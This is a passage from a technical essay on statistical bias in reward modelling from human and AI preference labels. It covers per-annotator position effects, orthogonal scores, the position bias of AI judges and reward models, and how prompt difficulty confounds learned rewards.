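Suppose 10,000 annotators supply 50 labels each, for a total of 500,000. Ignoring constants, the error in each position effect is $50^{-1/2}\approx0.14$.

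| Order | Error must be below | Labels each for 10,000 annotators | Are 50 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.038 | More than 10,000 | No |
| Second | 0.11 | More than 100 | No |
| Third | 0.19 | 22 or more | Yes |

Recruiting more annotators at 50 labels each makes the conditions harder to meet, because the confidence interval narrows while the bias stays the same. With 200,000 annotators, even third-order orthogonality would not be enough, since $50^3$ is 125,000.

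The constants also matter, because a label carries at most 0.25 units of information about a position effect. With 50 labels, the standard error is therefore at least 0.28, not 0.14. The table is useful for seeing how the requirements change with dataset size, but meeting them doesn't guarantee valid intervals. Bonhomme and colleagues also don't settle how to choose $q$ in practice. For a plain position effect, the analyst can avoid choosing $q$ by using the conditional logit.

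The reward can still be useful when the condition fails. When $\theta$ is small, maximum likelihood with a position effect for each annotator inflates the estimate of $\theta$ by a factor of about $T/(T-1)$, which is 2 with two labels per annotator, 1.25 with five and 1.02 with 50. With 500,000 labels in total, a 2% inflation can be about five standard errors, so a confidence interval would almost never contain the true value. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016) warns that intervals from fixed-effects estimators can severely undercover even in large samples. But a uniform 2% inflation of the reward hardly matters for training a language model.

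As with shrinkage, the inflation does more harm when it differs between domains. If each coding annotator has five labels and each poetry annotator has 50, separate reward coefficients for the two domains would be inflated by about 25% for coding and 2% for poetry.

### Personal slopes

Differencing, as in the conditional logit, removes an annotator's position effect because different sequences of choices can contain the same number of first-slot choices. If an annotator picks the first slot once in two comparisons, that choice could have come in either one, and the reward affects which is more likely.

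An annotator's personal taste for length is harder to remove. It adds $\lambda_k\ell_t$ to the log-odds, where $\ell_t$ is the difference in length, so the analyst has to condition on $\sum_t\ell_tY_t$ instead of the count. Suppose an annotator labels two comparisons, and the first-shown answer is longer by 0.7 standard deviations in one and by 1.3 in the other. The four possible pairs of choices give four different sums: 0, 0.7, 1.3 and 2.0. Conditioning on the sum therefore determines both choices and leaves no information about $\theta$.

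Bonhomme and colleagues show that this happens with any number of labels if the feature is continuous. With probability one, no two sequences of choices then give the same sum. Projecting out every function of the sum therefore leaves a score of zero, so no informative fully orthogonal score exists.

Finite-order orthogonality remains available, but raising the order can make the estimator worse. In a second simulation, Bonhomme and colleagues replace the personal intercept with a personal slope on a continuous feature. The second-order estimator has little bias, but the third-order estimator is biased and much more variable, and it doesn't exist in about a quarter of the simulated datasets. Three labels per unit remained for estimating $\theta$, and a third-order projection removes too much of their information.

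Real lengths are less of a problem than the theorem suggests, because they are whole numbers of words. If an annotator judges 50 comparisons and the answers never differ by more than 100 words, the sum has at most 10,001 possible values, while there are about $10^{15}$ sequences of choices. Many sequences must share a sum, so conditioning on it can leave information about $\theta$. With only two or three labels, sequences will rarely share a sum. Rounding the length differences into a few categories would make this more common, but then the analyst has to assume that annotators respond only to the category.

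Personal sensitivity is harder still, because it is a slope on the reward difference, which is usually continuous and depends on the unknown $\theta$. Conditioning also relies on the logistic curve, so the position effect may not cancel exactly if the noise in people's choices isn't logistic. Bonhomme and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Gary Chamberlain that most other models of binary choice have no informative fully orthogonal score, even for a personal intercept.

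### Position effects as a smooth function of traits

An analyst can avoid estimating 10,000 separate parameters by assuming that similar people have similar habits. If the position effect is a smooth function $b(W_k)$ of traits such as age and education, all 500,000 labels help to estimate one function. First-order orthogonality may then be enough. The same approach works for personal tastes and other slopes that differencing can't remove.

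Whether the estimated function meets the $n^{-1/4}$ condition depends on the number of traits. In standard theory, the error in estimating a function with two derivatives and $d$ continuous traits shrinks like $n^{-2/(4+d)}$. With 500,000 labels, this is about 0.02 for three traits, below the required 0.038, but about 0.07 for six traits, which is too large. Additional structure, such as separate additive effects for each trait, can reduce the error.

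This approach assumes that traits capture the differences between people. If the position effects of $+1$ and $-1$ in the 1,000-annotator example were unrelated to any recorded trait, the estimated function would be zero for everyone, and the coefficient would again be 0.80. The theory guarantees a good estimate of the average position effect at each combination of traits, but this can be a poor estimate of any individual's position effect.

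Existing evidence doesn't favour the assumption. In PRISM, Raj found that traits explained very little of how people used the rating scale. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who each chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Preferences varied greatly within each country, but the value dimensions studied explained little of the variation between countries. Country is therefore a weak proxy for an individual's preferences.

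People's stated values are not much more informative. *PEARL* (2026) tested this indirectly on PRISM by inverting some participants' ratings and measuring how badly a model trained on the original ratings predicted the inverted ones. People who had said they cared more about helpfulness were harder to predict after the inversion, but the correlation was only 0.18. This was the strongest correlation among the eight stated preferences, and creativity and personalisation showed none. None of this work measured position effects. These may follow traits more closely than preferences do, but nobody seems to have checked.

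Another option is to infer the relevant characteristics from the labels. Freeman and Kristensen (2026), in *Inference on Linear Regressions with Two-Way Unobserved Heterogeneity*, study a model where each outcome depends on an unknown smooth function of one hidden characteristic of the person and another of the period. They prove that an estimator based on orthogonal scores still has biases of order $1/T$ and $1/N$, because orthogonality protects against errors in estimating the function but not against errors in estimating the hidden characteristics. They remove the biases by combining sample splitting with an adjusted regression estimator.

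The result covers numerical outcomes in a linear model, so it could apply more readily to ratings than to choices. It also relies on observing many people in each period. Here, that would mean many annotators judging the same comparison, which doesn't happen when people write their own prompts.

### How many labels public datasets have

The smooth function of traits needs only the annotators' traits, but all the other methods need a record of who supplied each label. *PEARL* reports that user identifiers are available in PRISM and in OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations, but not in the widely used Anthropic HH dataset. It also lists Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, as lacking persistent identifiers. But LMSYS (2023), the group behind the site, included an anonymised user ID with each of the 33,000 conversations it released that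 year.

The table's last column gives the lowest order at which $N$ is below $T^q$, again ignoring constants. "Full" means that no order below $T$ is enough.

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Order needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 227 | About 184 on average | Second |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | Second |
| PRISM | 1,396 | About 30 on average | Third |
| OpenAssistant | About 10,000 | Under 5 (median) | Full |
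| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release | About 13,000 IP addresses | About 2.5 on average | Full |

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues collected an average of about 49 ratings from each of the 1,396 people who held conversations. But when answers to the same message are compared, each set gives one fewer independent difference than it has ratings, which leaves about 30 per person. Only about 16 of these come from the opening prompts, where the answers were from different models.

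Zhang and colleagues released the Community Alignment dataset with their survey. Its designers wanted many conversations per person to support research on personalisation, and one annotator completed 249. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so the dataset also has some of the shared comparisons that PRISM lacks.

MultiPref comes closest to meeting even the first-order condition, because a fairly small group of annotators provided its four annotations on each of 10,461 pairs. Sampling comparisons at random can undo this advantage. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it can leave some annotators with only one comparison, so they added all of one annotator's comparisons at a time until they had enough data.

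The two-label example is close to reality for Chatbot Arena. According to LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations* page, the dataset's 33,000 conversations came from 13,000 IP addresses. Arena (2024) reports a similar ratio for all votes in the site's first three months, about 53,000 from 19,000 addresses. IP addresses correspond only roughly to people. Anyone who voted once contributes nothing to a conditional likelihood, and fitting a separate position effect for each voter could roughly double the estimated reward differences.

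Small expert panels, by contrast, have few annotators and many labels from each. For *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 participants made 42,235 comparisons of images of public spaces, or about 2,350 each. With so few annotators, ordinary maximum likelihood with fixed effects works well. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) makes the same point about any dataset with a fixed number of large groups.

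A developer collecting new data can choose how many annotators to divide the labels among. With 500,000 labels, first-order orthogonality would require fewer than about 700 annotators with more than 700 labels each, while third-order orthogonality would allow about 18,000 annotators with 28 each. The smaller group is less representative. In the earlier example of tastes for length, the average taste of 700 people would typically shift the log-odds by 0.03, compared with about 0.006 for 18,000.

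## Whether randomising the order removes position bias

Position is the easiest nuisance to control. An experimenter can't change an annotator's taste for length, but can randomise which answer appears first and so know the probability of each order exactly. Randomising the order removes position bias in a linear model, but the logistic model used in reward training still underestimates the difference between the two answers, even though it ranks the better one higher.

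The linear case is simple. In the earlier example with numerical labels, accuracy had a true coefficient of 1 and every annotator added 0.5 for the first position. The stronger system usually came first, so the accuracy difference $A$ between the first-shown and second-shown answers had a mean of 1. An analyst who ignores position then gets a coefficient of 1.25. With a random order, each difference is equally likely to appear with a plus or a minus sign. The mean of $A$ becomes zero, and the position effect drops out:

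$$\frac{E[A(A+0.5)]}{E[A^2]}=\frac{2+0.5\times 0}{2}=1.$$

### Why the logistic model behaves differently

Let an annotator have sensitivity $\gamma$ and position effect $\beta$, and let one answer be better than the other by $x$. With a random order, the annotator picks the better answer with probability

$$m(x)=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\gamma x+\beta)+\sigma(\gamma x-\beta)\big].$$

Equal answers still tie, since $m(0)=\tfrac12$ for any $\beta$. But the choices respond less to quality than they should.

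An annotator who picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a net preference for the first slot of $D=0.9-0.1=0.8$. (In this section, $D$ denotes this preference, not the difference in features.) If one answer improves slightly, its chance of winning rises from 90% when it comes first and from 10% when it comes second. At both points the probability rises at a rate of $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ per unit of log-odds, compared with 0.25 at 50%. Averaged over the two orders, the answer's chance of winning is close to 50% but rises at the slower rate, so a fit without a position term estimates the sensitivity at $0.09/0.25=36\%$ of its true value.

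In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues derive the general formula:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\log\frac{m(x)}{1-m(x)}\bigg|_{x=0}=4\gamma\,\sigma(\beta)\,\sigma(-\beta)=\gamma\,(1-D^2),\qquad D=\tanh(\beta/2).$$

In a logistic model, averaging over one variable can change the coefficient of another even when the two are independent. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. Randomisation can't prevent it because it isn't caused by confounding.

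The factor $1-D^2$ applies to small differences. With $D=0.8$ and $\gamma=1$, true differences of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.39, 0.93 and 2.56. Larger differences shrink proportionally less, which is the opposite of what happens when some annotators click at random.

Randomisation removes the first-order error. For a small position effect, $1-D^2\approx1-\beta^2/4$, so the loss of sensitivity is roughly proportional to $\beta^2$. Liu and colleagues prove that this also holds when the analyst estimates scores and sensitivities jointly, provided that position is the only omitted effect. The design thus gives the same kind of protection as a Neyman-orthogonal score, but only around the guess that the position effect is zero. An effect of 0.5 reduces the sensitivity by 6%, while the effect of 2.2 in the example reduces it by 64%. Each system also has to come first equally often for each annotator and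 comparison, not just overall.

### Tests on AI judges

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 18 AI judges that had compared answers to 990 questions. On 594 of the questions, they estimated the systems' scores and each judge's position effect, using a conditional logit on pairs that the judge had seen in both orders. On 198 other questions, they held the scores fixed and estimated each judge's sensitivity without and with the position effect. The ratio of the first estimate to the second was usable for 15 judges, and its logarithm had a correlation of 0.99 with the logarithm of the predicted ratio. Llama-4-Scout, for example, strongly favoured the second slot ($D=-0.71$). Its estimated sensitivity was 0.36 without the position effect and 0.67 with it, a ratio of 0.53 against a predicted 0.49.

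The correlation makes the formula look slightly better than it is, because four strongly biased judges supply most of the variation. For the other 11 of the 15 judges, the formula predicts a loss of 13% or less. For one of the four, the ratio was 0.47 and the formula predicted 0.38. The three judges without a usable ratio picked the first slot almost every time. Two of them still had an estimated sensitivity of zero after the adjustment, so a judge can have a strong position bias and also be bad at telling answers apart.

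Adding a position term greatly improved predictions of the judges' choices on new questions. The table gives the log loss (lower is better).

| Dataset | Without position | With position | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.623 | 0.482 | 23% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.505 | 17% |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.437 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.529 | 14% |

These reductions are weak evidence that the estimates of answer quality improved, because a judge that nearly always picks the first slot is easy to predict once the model includes the slot. The more relevant test used the scores to predict 1,689 human votes on MT-Bench, where the position term reduced the log loss from 0.569 to 0.560, or 1.5%. Adding the term also swapped the top two of the six systems, putting GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1, and the whole ranking then matched the one from human votes.

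### When an order effect can be identified

An explicit position term works only if the data can separate position from quality. In *DIAL*, Cai and colleagues give an exact condition for judges that compare a fixed list of items. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and A before C. If $L$ denotes the log-odds of picking the first-shown item and $s$ an item's score, then

$$L_{AB}+L_{BC}-L_{AC}=(s_A-s_B+\beta)+(s_B-s_C+\beta)-(s_A-s_C+\beta)=\beta.$$

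The scores cancel around the loop and leave the position effect. Cai and colleagues prove that, when comparisons connect all the items, the data identify $\beta$ if and only if there is at least one loop where the position terms don't cancel. Three items compared with one another always satisfy this, because three terms of $+\beta$ or $-\beta$ can't sum to zero. A single pair shown in both orders is also enough. The condition fails if, say, new systems always appear first and old systems always second, so that a preference for new systems can't be distinguished from a preference for the first slot.

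A swapped pair is a more trustworthy loop than a triangle because it holds the text fixed and needs no assumption about other items. A triangle gives the right answer only if the judge's choices follow a single set of scores.

Preference datasets for reward models often have only two answers per prompt, judged once, so they contain no loops. A random order still helps because it makes the first-shown and second-shown answers equally good on average. If the first is chosen more often overall, the difference has to come from position.

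Cai and colleagues also tested a very unbalanced display order by swapping only 5% of the pairs for five order-sensitive AI judges on three benchmarks. A pooled fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, and worse still when they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. Fits with a position term stayed stable.

### The consequence for rewards

*OSCAR* and *DIAL* rank a fixed list of systems using AI judges. Their results should carry over to reward models because the labels follow the same equation, but neither paper tests this.

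If all annotators have the same position effect and the order is random, the effect mainly rescales the reward, and developers can undo most of this rescaling by adjusting the penalty $\tau$.

Biased annotators do more damage when they label mostly one kind of prompt, as with the specialists and the hurried crowd earlier. Suppose an AI judge with $D=0.8$ labels the poetry prompts, and careful specialists with no position effect label the coding prompts. A true difference of 1 stays at 1 in coding but becomes 0.39 in poetry. The language model therefore learns too little from the poetry labels, even though the order was random and every poetry comparison favours the right answer on average.

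Position effects can also vary with what the judge is asked to assess. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judge models in several languages, the average lean towards the first slot was 0.20 for relevance and 0.06 for naturalness. If these figures are close to $D$, small differences would shrink by 4% and 0.4%, which hardly matters. Uneven shrinkage is a more serious risk when different judges label different domains. In the *OSCAR* data, $D$ ranged from −0.71 to 0.94, although nine of the 18 judges were within 0.26 of zero and would lose less than 7% of their sensitivity.

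### Measured effects in AI judges and reward models

Researchers often measure position bias by showing a judge each pair in both orders and counting how often it picks the same slot twice. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which studied AI systems choosing between texts, this share ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. But the measure mixes position bias with noise, since a judge that tossed a coin would pick the same slot twice in half of all pairs. A gap between the first-slot and second-slot shares is better evidence of position bias. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges picked the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second for 4.2%, whereas noise alone should produce roughly equal shares.

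Some reward models read both answers together and judge which is better, so they can have a position bias of their own. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five such models with the answers in their original order and then with every pair swapped. On PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following, RRM-7B's accuracy was 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other. The average of the two is 52.7%, barely better than chance. Across six tests, the average gap between orders ranged from 22.1 points for RRM-7B to 1.3 for their own model.

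Xu and colleagues attribute their model's stability to training with a random order, but they don't compare it with the same model trained in a fixed order. Another result suggests that random order isn't always enough to remove position bias. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that learned to prefer the first reply even though its training pairs were in random order. Its accuracy was 94.9% when the better reply came first and 19.2% when the replies were swapped. In 75.8% of pairs, it preferred whichever reply came first.

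A reward model that scores each answer separately can't do this, but it can still respond to the order of options inside a prompt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five such models multiple-choice questions and varied the position of the correct option. On grade-school mathematics, the accuracy of Skywork-Llama-8B differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. Because the list is part of the text the model reads, randomising the display order during labelling wouldn't address this effect, but projection can. Fein and colleagues used it to reduce the gap to 19 points, and to reduce larger gaps in an older model by much more.

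### Human annotators

Good data on human position effects are scarce. The largest available figure is a lean of 5.1 percentage points towards the second answer in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Separate helpfulness ratings of the same answers show a similar gap of 5.4 points. This is consistent with the second answers being better, but doesn't establish it, because annotators could see both answers when they rated them. Even if position caused the whole gap, the average lean would be about 0.065 with ties excluded, which would shrink small differences by only 0.4%.

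Other human data have different problems. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, the correct answer was in the second position for most of the items that people saw, so their choices reflect correctness as well as position. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) measured order bias in people, with 75 annotators and 750 pairs in batches of 30. But with 30 choices per person, the standard error of each person's position effect is at least 0.37, which is too large to identify any but the most biased annotators.

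Individual effects matter because the shrinkage depends on the average of $D^2$, not on the square of the average $D$. If half of the annotators have $D=0.5$ and half have $D=-0.5$, the two slots win equally often overall, but small differences shrink by 25%. The nearly even split among humans described earlier therefore doesn't rule out substantial shrinkage. To settle the question, researchers would need to show many pairs to the same people in both orders, far enough apart that they don't remember their first choice.

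### Comparing the remedies

The table gives the estimate that each remedy would converge to if the true difference is 1 and the annotator has $\gamma=1$ and $D=0.8$.

| Remedy | Estimate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random order alone | 0.39 | Shrinks rewards unevenly if annotators differ |
| Both orders, averaging the verdicts | 0.39 | Same shrinkage, twice the judging |
| Both orders, averaging the log-odds | 1.00 | Needs probabilities, not single verdicts |
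| Both orders, keeping only consistent pairs | 2.00 | Discards 75% of the pairs |
| Random order with a position term | 1.00 | Needs a record of order and annotator |
| Random order with an orthogonal score | 1.00 | Needs the same record and good nuisance estimates |

Averaging an AI judge's verdicts from both orders, often called swap-and-average, is a common remedy for position bias. It reduces noise and balances the two orders exactly, but its expected value is $m(x)$, the same as with a random order. When Liu and colleagues applied it to real judgments, the median sensitivity was 93% of the position-adjusted value, and Llama-4-Scout's was 54%. Xu and colleagues use this average as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a judge with a strong position bias would shrink that reward too.

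Averaging the log-odds avoids the problem. In the example, the better answer wins 96.1% of the time when it comes first and 23.2% when it comes second. The log-odds are 3.2 and −1.2, and their average is exactly 1. Cai and colleagues prove that this works for any constant position effect. The method suits AI judges that report a probability for each verdict. A single yes-or-no choice has infinite log-odds, so it can't be averaged this way.

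Keeping only consistent pairs has a less obvious effect. Xu and colleagues do this when they build training pairs for DPO. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that both favour the better answer, against both favouring the worse one, are

$$\frac{\sigma(\gamma x+\beta)\,\sigma(\gamma x-\beta)}{\sigma(-\gamma x-\beta)\,\sigma(-\gamma x+\beta)}=e^{2\gamma x}.$$

The position effect cancels completely, but the log-odds double. Doubling is harmless if it applies to every pair, since the developer can halve the rewards afterwards. It becomes a problem if the developer mixes these pairs with ordinary labels.

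An explicit position term is probably the best default. It removes the shrinkage without doubling the number of judgements, and randomising the order ensures that the data can identify it. A single shared term is not enough if annotators favour different positions, but separate terms run into the incidental-parameter problem when annotators have few labels each. The conditional logit is safer in that case.

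An orthogonal score adds protection when the position effect is complicated, such as when it varies with the length and topic of the answers. If the analyst estimates the effect in the example as 2.1 instead of 2.2, ordinary training with the effect fixed at 2.1 gives an estimated reward difference of 0.94. With the same estimate and an accurate weighted mean, the orthogonal score gives 1.00. But if the analyst leaves position out by setting both the position effect and the weighted mean to zero, the orthogonal score is the same as ordinary training and again gives 0.39.

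## Whether prompt difficulty can be separated from reward

Developers can randomise the order of two answers, but they can't vary the difficulty of a given prompt. A hard prompt may affect preference labels by lowering the ratings of all its answers, making choices between them noisier, or attracting a different kind of annotator. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the effect of the lower ratings, but not the noise or the change of annotator.

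### Hard prompts with lower ratings

Suppose difficulty lowers the perceived quality of every answer to prompt $x$ by $c(x)$. A shift like this cancels when annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* states this result as a formal proposition.

The shift from prompt difficulty doesn't cancel in ratings. Suppose half the prompts are hard, and answers to hard prompts score 20 points lower on a 100-point scale. If 80% of answers to hard prompts contain code, against 20% of answers to easy ones, then answers with code score 12 points lower on average than answers without it, even if annotators don't care about code. Subtracting each prompt's average rating removes this bias. In a linear model, unlike a logistic one, estimating thousands of prompt averages doesn't bias the coefficients.

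The shift also remains when annotators compare answers to different prompts, because the log-odds then contain $c(x_2)-c(x_1)$. The reward model therefore learns the difficulty of the prompts along with the quality of the answers. Even so, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, found that cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt ones. They used answers from six language models to prompts from two datasets, with 40,000 comparisons in each run. They then used each reward model to pick the best of many answers to the same test prompt.

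Cross-prompt comparisons helped most when the two answers to a prompt were alike. Sun and colleagues created such pairs by scoring ten answers per prompt and taking the middle two. Same-prompt comparisons of these answers often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt comparisons worked well. When they took the best and worst of the ten instead, cross-prompt comparisons were no longer needed. Randomly chosen pairs had about the same average reward difference as the similar pairs, so ordinary preference datasets may have too little variety within prompts.

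The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), attributes this to label accuracy. If rewards within a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the annotator has a sensitivity of 1, about 67.5% of labels favour the better answer. If the prompts' average rewards also have a standard deviation of 1, cross-prompt comparisons involve larger reward differences, and the figure for those comparisons rises to 72.5%.

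Label accuracy is only part of the explanation, because some of the extra correct labels reflect which prompt was easier, and that doesn't help in choosing between two answers to one prompt. The paper's theory also favours comparing answers with similar rewards, since estimates of a reward difference become unreliable when one answer is almost always chosen. The improvement is real, because the experiments measured choices within a prompt. But the labels came from an existing reward model with simulated noise, and that model scores every answer on one scale. People might be much less reliable when comparing an answer about tax law with a poem.

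Prompts can also change what makes an answer good. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that prompt effects are rarely additive, and give the example of conciseness, which is more valuable in a summary than in creative writing. Such an effect doesn't cancel, but it is part of the reward $r(x,y)$, and a reward model that takes the prompt as input can learn it.

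### Hard prompts with noisier choices

On a hard maths problem, answer A might be right and answer B wrong, but few annotators can check. On an easy question, both answers might be right, with A slightly clearer. Annotators might choose A equally often in both cases, although the difference in quality is much larger for the maths problem.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study this ambiguity in a model where the perceived quality of each answer follows a normal distribution, with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, annotators choose A with probability

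$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of A and B | 1 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Standard deviation of each | 1 | 3 |
| Annotators choose A over B | 76% | 76% |
| Annotators rate A above 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Annotators rate A above 3 | 2% | 50% |

However many times annotators compare A and B, their choices cannot distinguish the two columns, and a Bradley-Terry model would estimate a reward difference of 1.15 for both prompts. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive constant leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. A single constant for the whole dataset would be harmless, as before. But if annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. This is the same ambiguity as with an annotator's sensitivity, except that it varies by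 prompt. A language model trained on the estimated rewards would learn too little from hard prompts.

### Two anchor labels

The last two rows of the table show how to resolve the ambiguity. Fang and colleagues add two labels for each answer, which record whether its perceived quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

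$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

For answer A to the hard prompt, the thresholds 0 and 3 give $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so $s=3$ and $r=3$. For the easy prompt, they give $z_1=1$ and $z_2=-2$, so $s=1$ and $r=1$. A single threshold at 0 would not distinguish the two cases, because 84% of annotators rate A above 0 in both.

In practice, a neural network estimates $r$ and $s$ from comparisons and anchor labels together, so the developer doesn't need many labels for each answer. The error bound depends mainly on the size of the smaller dataset. In the experiments, using half the anchor labels reduced accuracy only slightly.

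The table below gives accuracy in per cent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with anchor labels from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RewardBench is a standard test of reward models, and PPE-P is a test based on human preferences.

| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry | Mean and spread, no anchors | Mean and spread, two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
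| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3 | 57.7 | 58.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4 | 78.7 | 83.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9 | 60.3 | 61.4 |

Estimating a spread without anchors brings little benefit, as the theory predicts. The estimated means and spreads were also strongly correlated without anchors, and less so with them. But the large improvements on RewardBench may instead come from DeepSeek's evaluations of each answer, which the anchor labels contain and the other models never received. A fairer comparison would give the same evaluations to a Bradley-Terry model.

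The source of the anchors matters even more for measuring difficulty. The proof assumes that anchor labels and comparisons reflect the same perceived quality, including the noise. DeepSeek's scores don't contain the annotators' noise, so they can't show how much less reliable people are on hard prompts. The annotators themselves would have to label each answer to show that, using categories such as poor, acceptable and good. Differences in their strictness, which cancel in comparisons, would then inflate the spread by about 10%, from 23.5 points to 25.8, based on Raj's estimates for PRISM.

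Cross-prompt comparisons could also resolve the ambiguity in this model. Suppose annotators compare A and B separately with a third answer, written for another prompt, that has a reward of 0 and a noise standard deviation of 1. B wins half the time under both the hard prompt's values and the easy prompt's, but A wins 83% of the time under the hard prompt's values and 76% under the easy prompt's. This works only if each answer has its own noise and people judge unrelated answers as reliably as related ones. Response times are another option because, under the drift-diffusion model in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, they help separate the reward difference from the annotator's caution.

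### Kallus's method for an unknown link function

Another approach uses a weaker assumption about noise instead of extra labels. The link function, which turns a reward difference into a choice probability, is logistic in the Bradley-Terry model. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) allows any increasing link function, as long as it is the same for every comparison.

The method trains the language model directly, as DPO does. With the usual penalty, a policy $\pi$ implies a reward difference, called the index, of

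$$t(x,y_0,y_1)=\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}.$$

Kallus assumes that the prompt and answers affect the choice only through this one number, the index, so the model is a single-index model. The orthogonal version of the method computes the index for every comparison under the current policy, then estimates the link by regressing the choices on the index. It then updates the policy to make the observed choices more probable under that link, and repeats these steps. The link is the nuisance parameter, and Kallus proves that errors in estimating it have only a second-order effect on the policy.

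The method learns the reward up to a constant for each prompt and one positive scale for the whole dataset. Choices don't determine the constants or the scale, as in the earlier models. Kallus sets the scale by fixing in advance how far the policy may move from the reference model. The orthogonal version's loss doesn't determine the sign of the reward either, so this version needs a final check that the index correlates positively with the choices.

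Even when the link is unknown, choices reveal more than the order of the reward differences, because the differences must add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2. Cubing the differences would preserve their order but give 1, 1 and 8, and 1 plus 1 is not 8. This argument requires at least three possible answers to a prompt and data that could include all three comparisons.

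The method can therefore correct distortions that are the same for every prompt. In the earlier example, where half the annotators click at random, true differences of 1, 2 and 4 shrank to 0.47, 0.80 and 1.05. Kallus's method could recover the ratio 1:2:4 if the share of random clickers is the same for every prompt.

Kallus's simulations test a distortion of this kind. The link is the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. A random display order produces the same link when all annotators share one position effect. Across 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 comparisons each, DPO got worse as the shift grew, and the orthogonal version did best throughout. In a small test with the language model Qwen3-0.6B and simulated choices on 5,000 prompts, DPO was again affected most, but the orthogonal version was less stable than a variant that compares pairs with other pairs.

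Noise that depends on the prompt breaks the method's main assumption. If sensitivity $\gamma(x)$ is 2 on easy prompts and 0.5 on hard ones, the choices fit a single-index model perfectly, but with the reward $\gamma(x)\,r(x,y)$ instead of $r(x,y)$. The method would learn this distorted reward, as Bradley-Terry does, and the fit would not reveal the error.

Kallus acknowledges that if noise can vary freely between comparisons, choices generally identify little more than which answer is better. Linear rewards are an exception because, if one set of coefficients applies to every prompt, the pattern of better and worse answers can determine the direction of those coefficients, whatever the noise on each prompt. The basic estimator for this case converges as slowly as the sign estimator.

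### When difficulty affects who judges

Prompt difficulty becomes a confounder when it influences who judges the answers. Specialists ask harder questions than beginners, and in many datasets people judge answers to their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this problem with potential outcomes, the standard framework for studying cause and effect in medicine and economics.

They treat a prompt and a pair of answers as a treatment, like a drug in a clinical trial. Each person has a potential label $L(x;y,y')$ for every possible prompt and pair, which is the choice they would make if they saw it. The data contain this label only for what the person actually saw. Two main assumptions make it possible to fill in the rest:

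- Unconfoundedness: people's potential labels are independent of which prompts and answers they see.
- Overlap: every prompt and pair had some chance of being shown.

If both hold, the observed choices on a comparison match what the whole population would have chosen on average:

$$E[L(x;y,y')]=E[L\mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y'].$$

Self-written prompts violate unconfoundedness if the reasons for asking a question also affect how people judge the answers. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that medical experts ask about niche topics and also prefer detailed answers. Suppose experts prefer the detailed answer by 1 and everyone else prefers the simple one by 1. If experts write 80% of the niche medical prompts, 64% of the labels on those prompts favour the detailed answer, and the reward model scores it 0.57 higher. If experts make up 10% of the population and developers assign the same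 prompts at random, only 32% of the labels favour the detailed answer, and the reward model scores the simple one 0.78 higher.

Which of these is right depends on the target. A lead of 0.57 for detail is appropriate if the same mix of people will keep asking such questions, but it would be a mistake if a hospital used the model to explain the same topics to patients.

A developer who records annotators' expertise can model experts and non-experts separately. Unconfoundedness and overlap must then hold within each group, so some non-experts must have judged niche medical prompts. Literal overlap is impossible with text because most prompts occur only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require only that every relevant combination of underlying features, such as topic and level of detail, can occur in each group.

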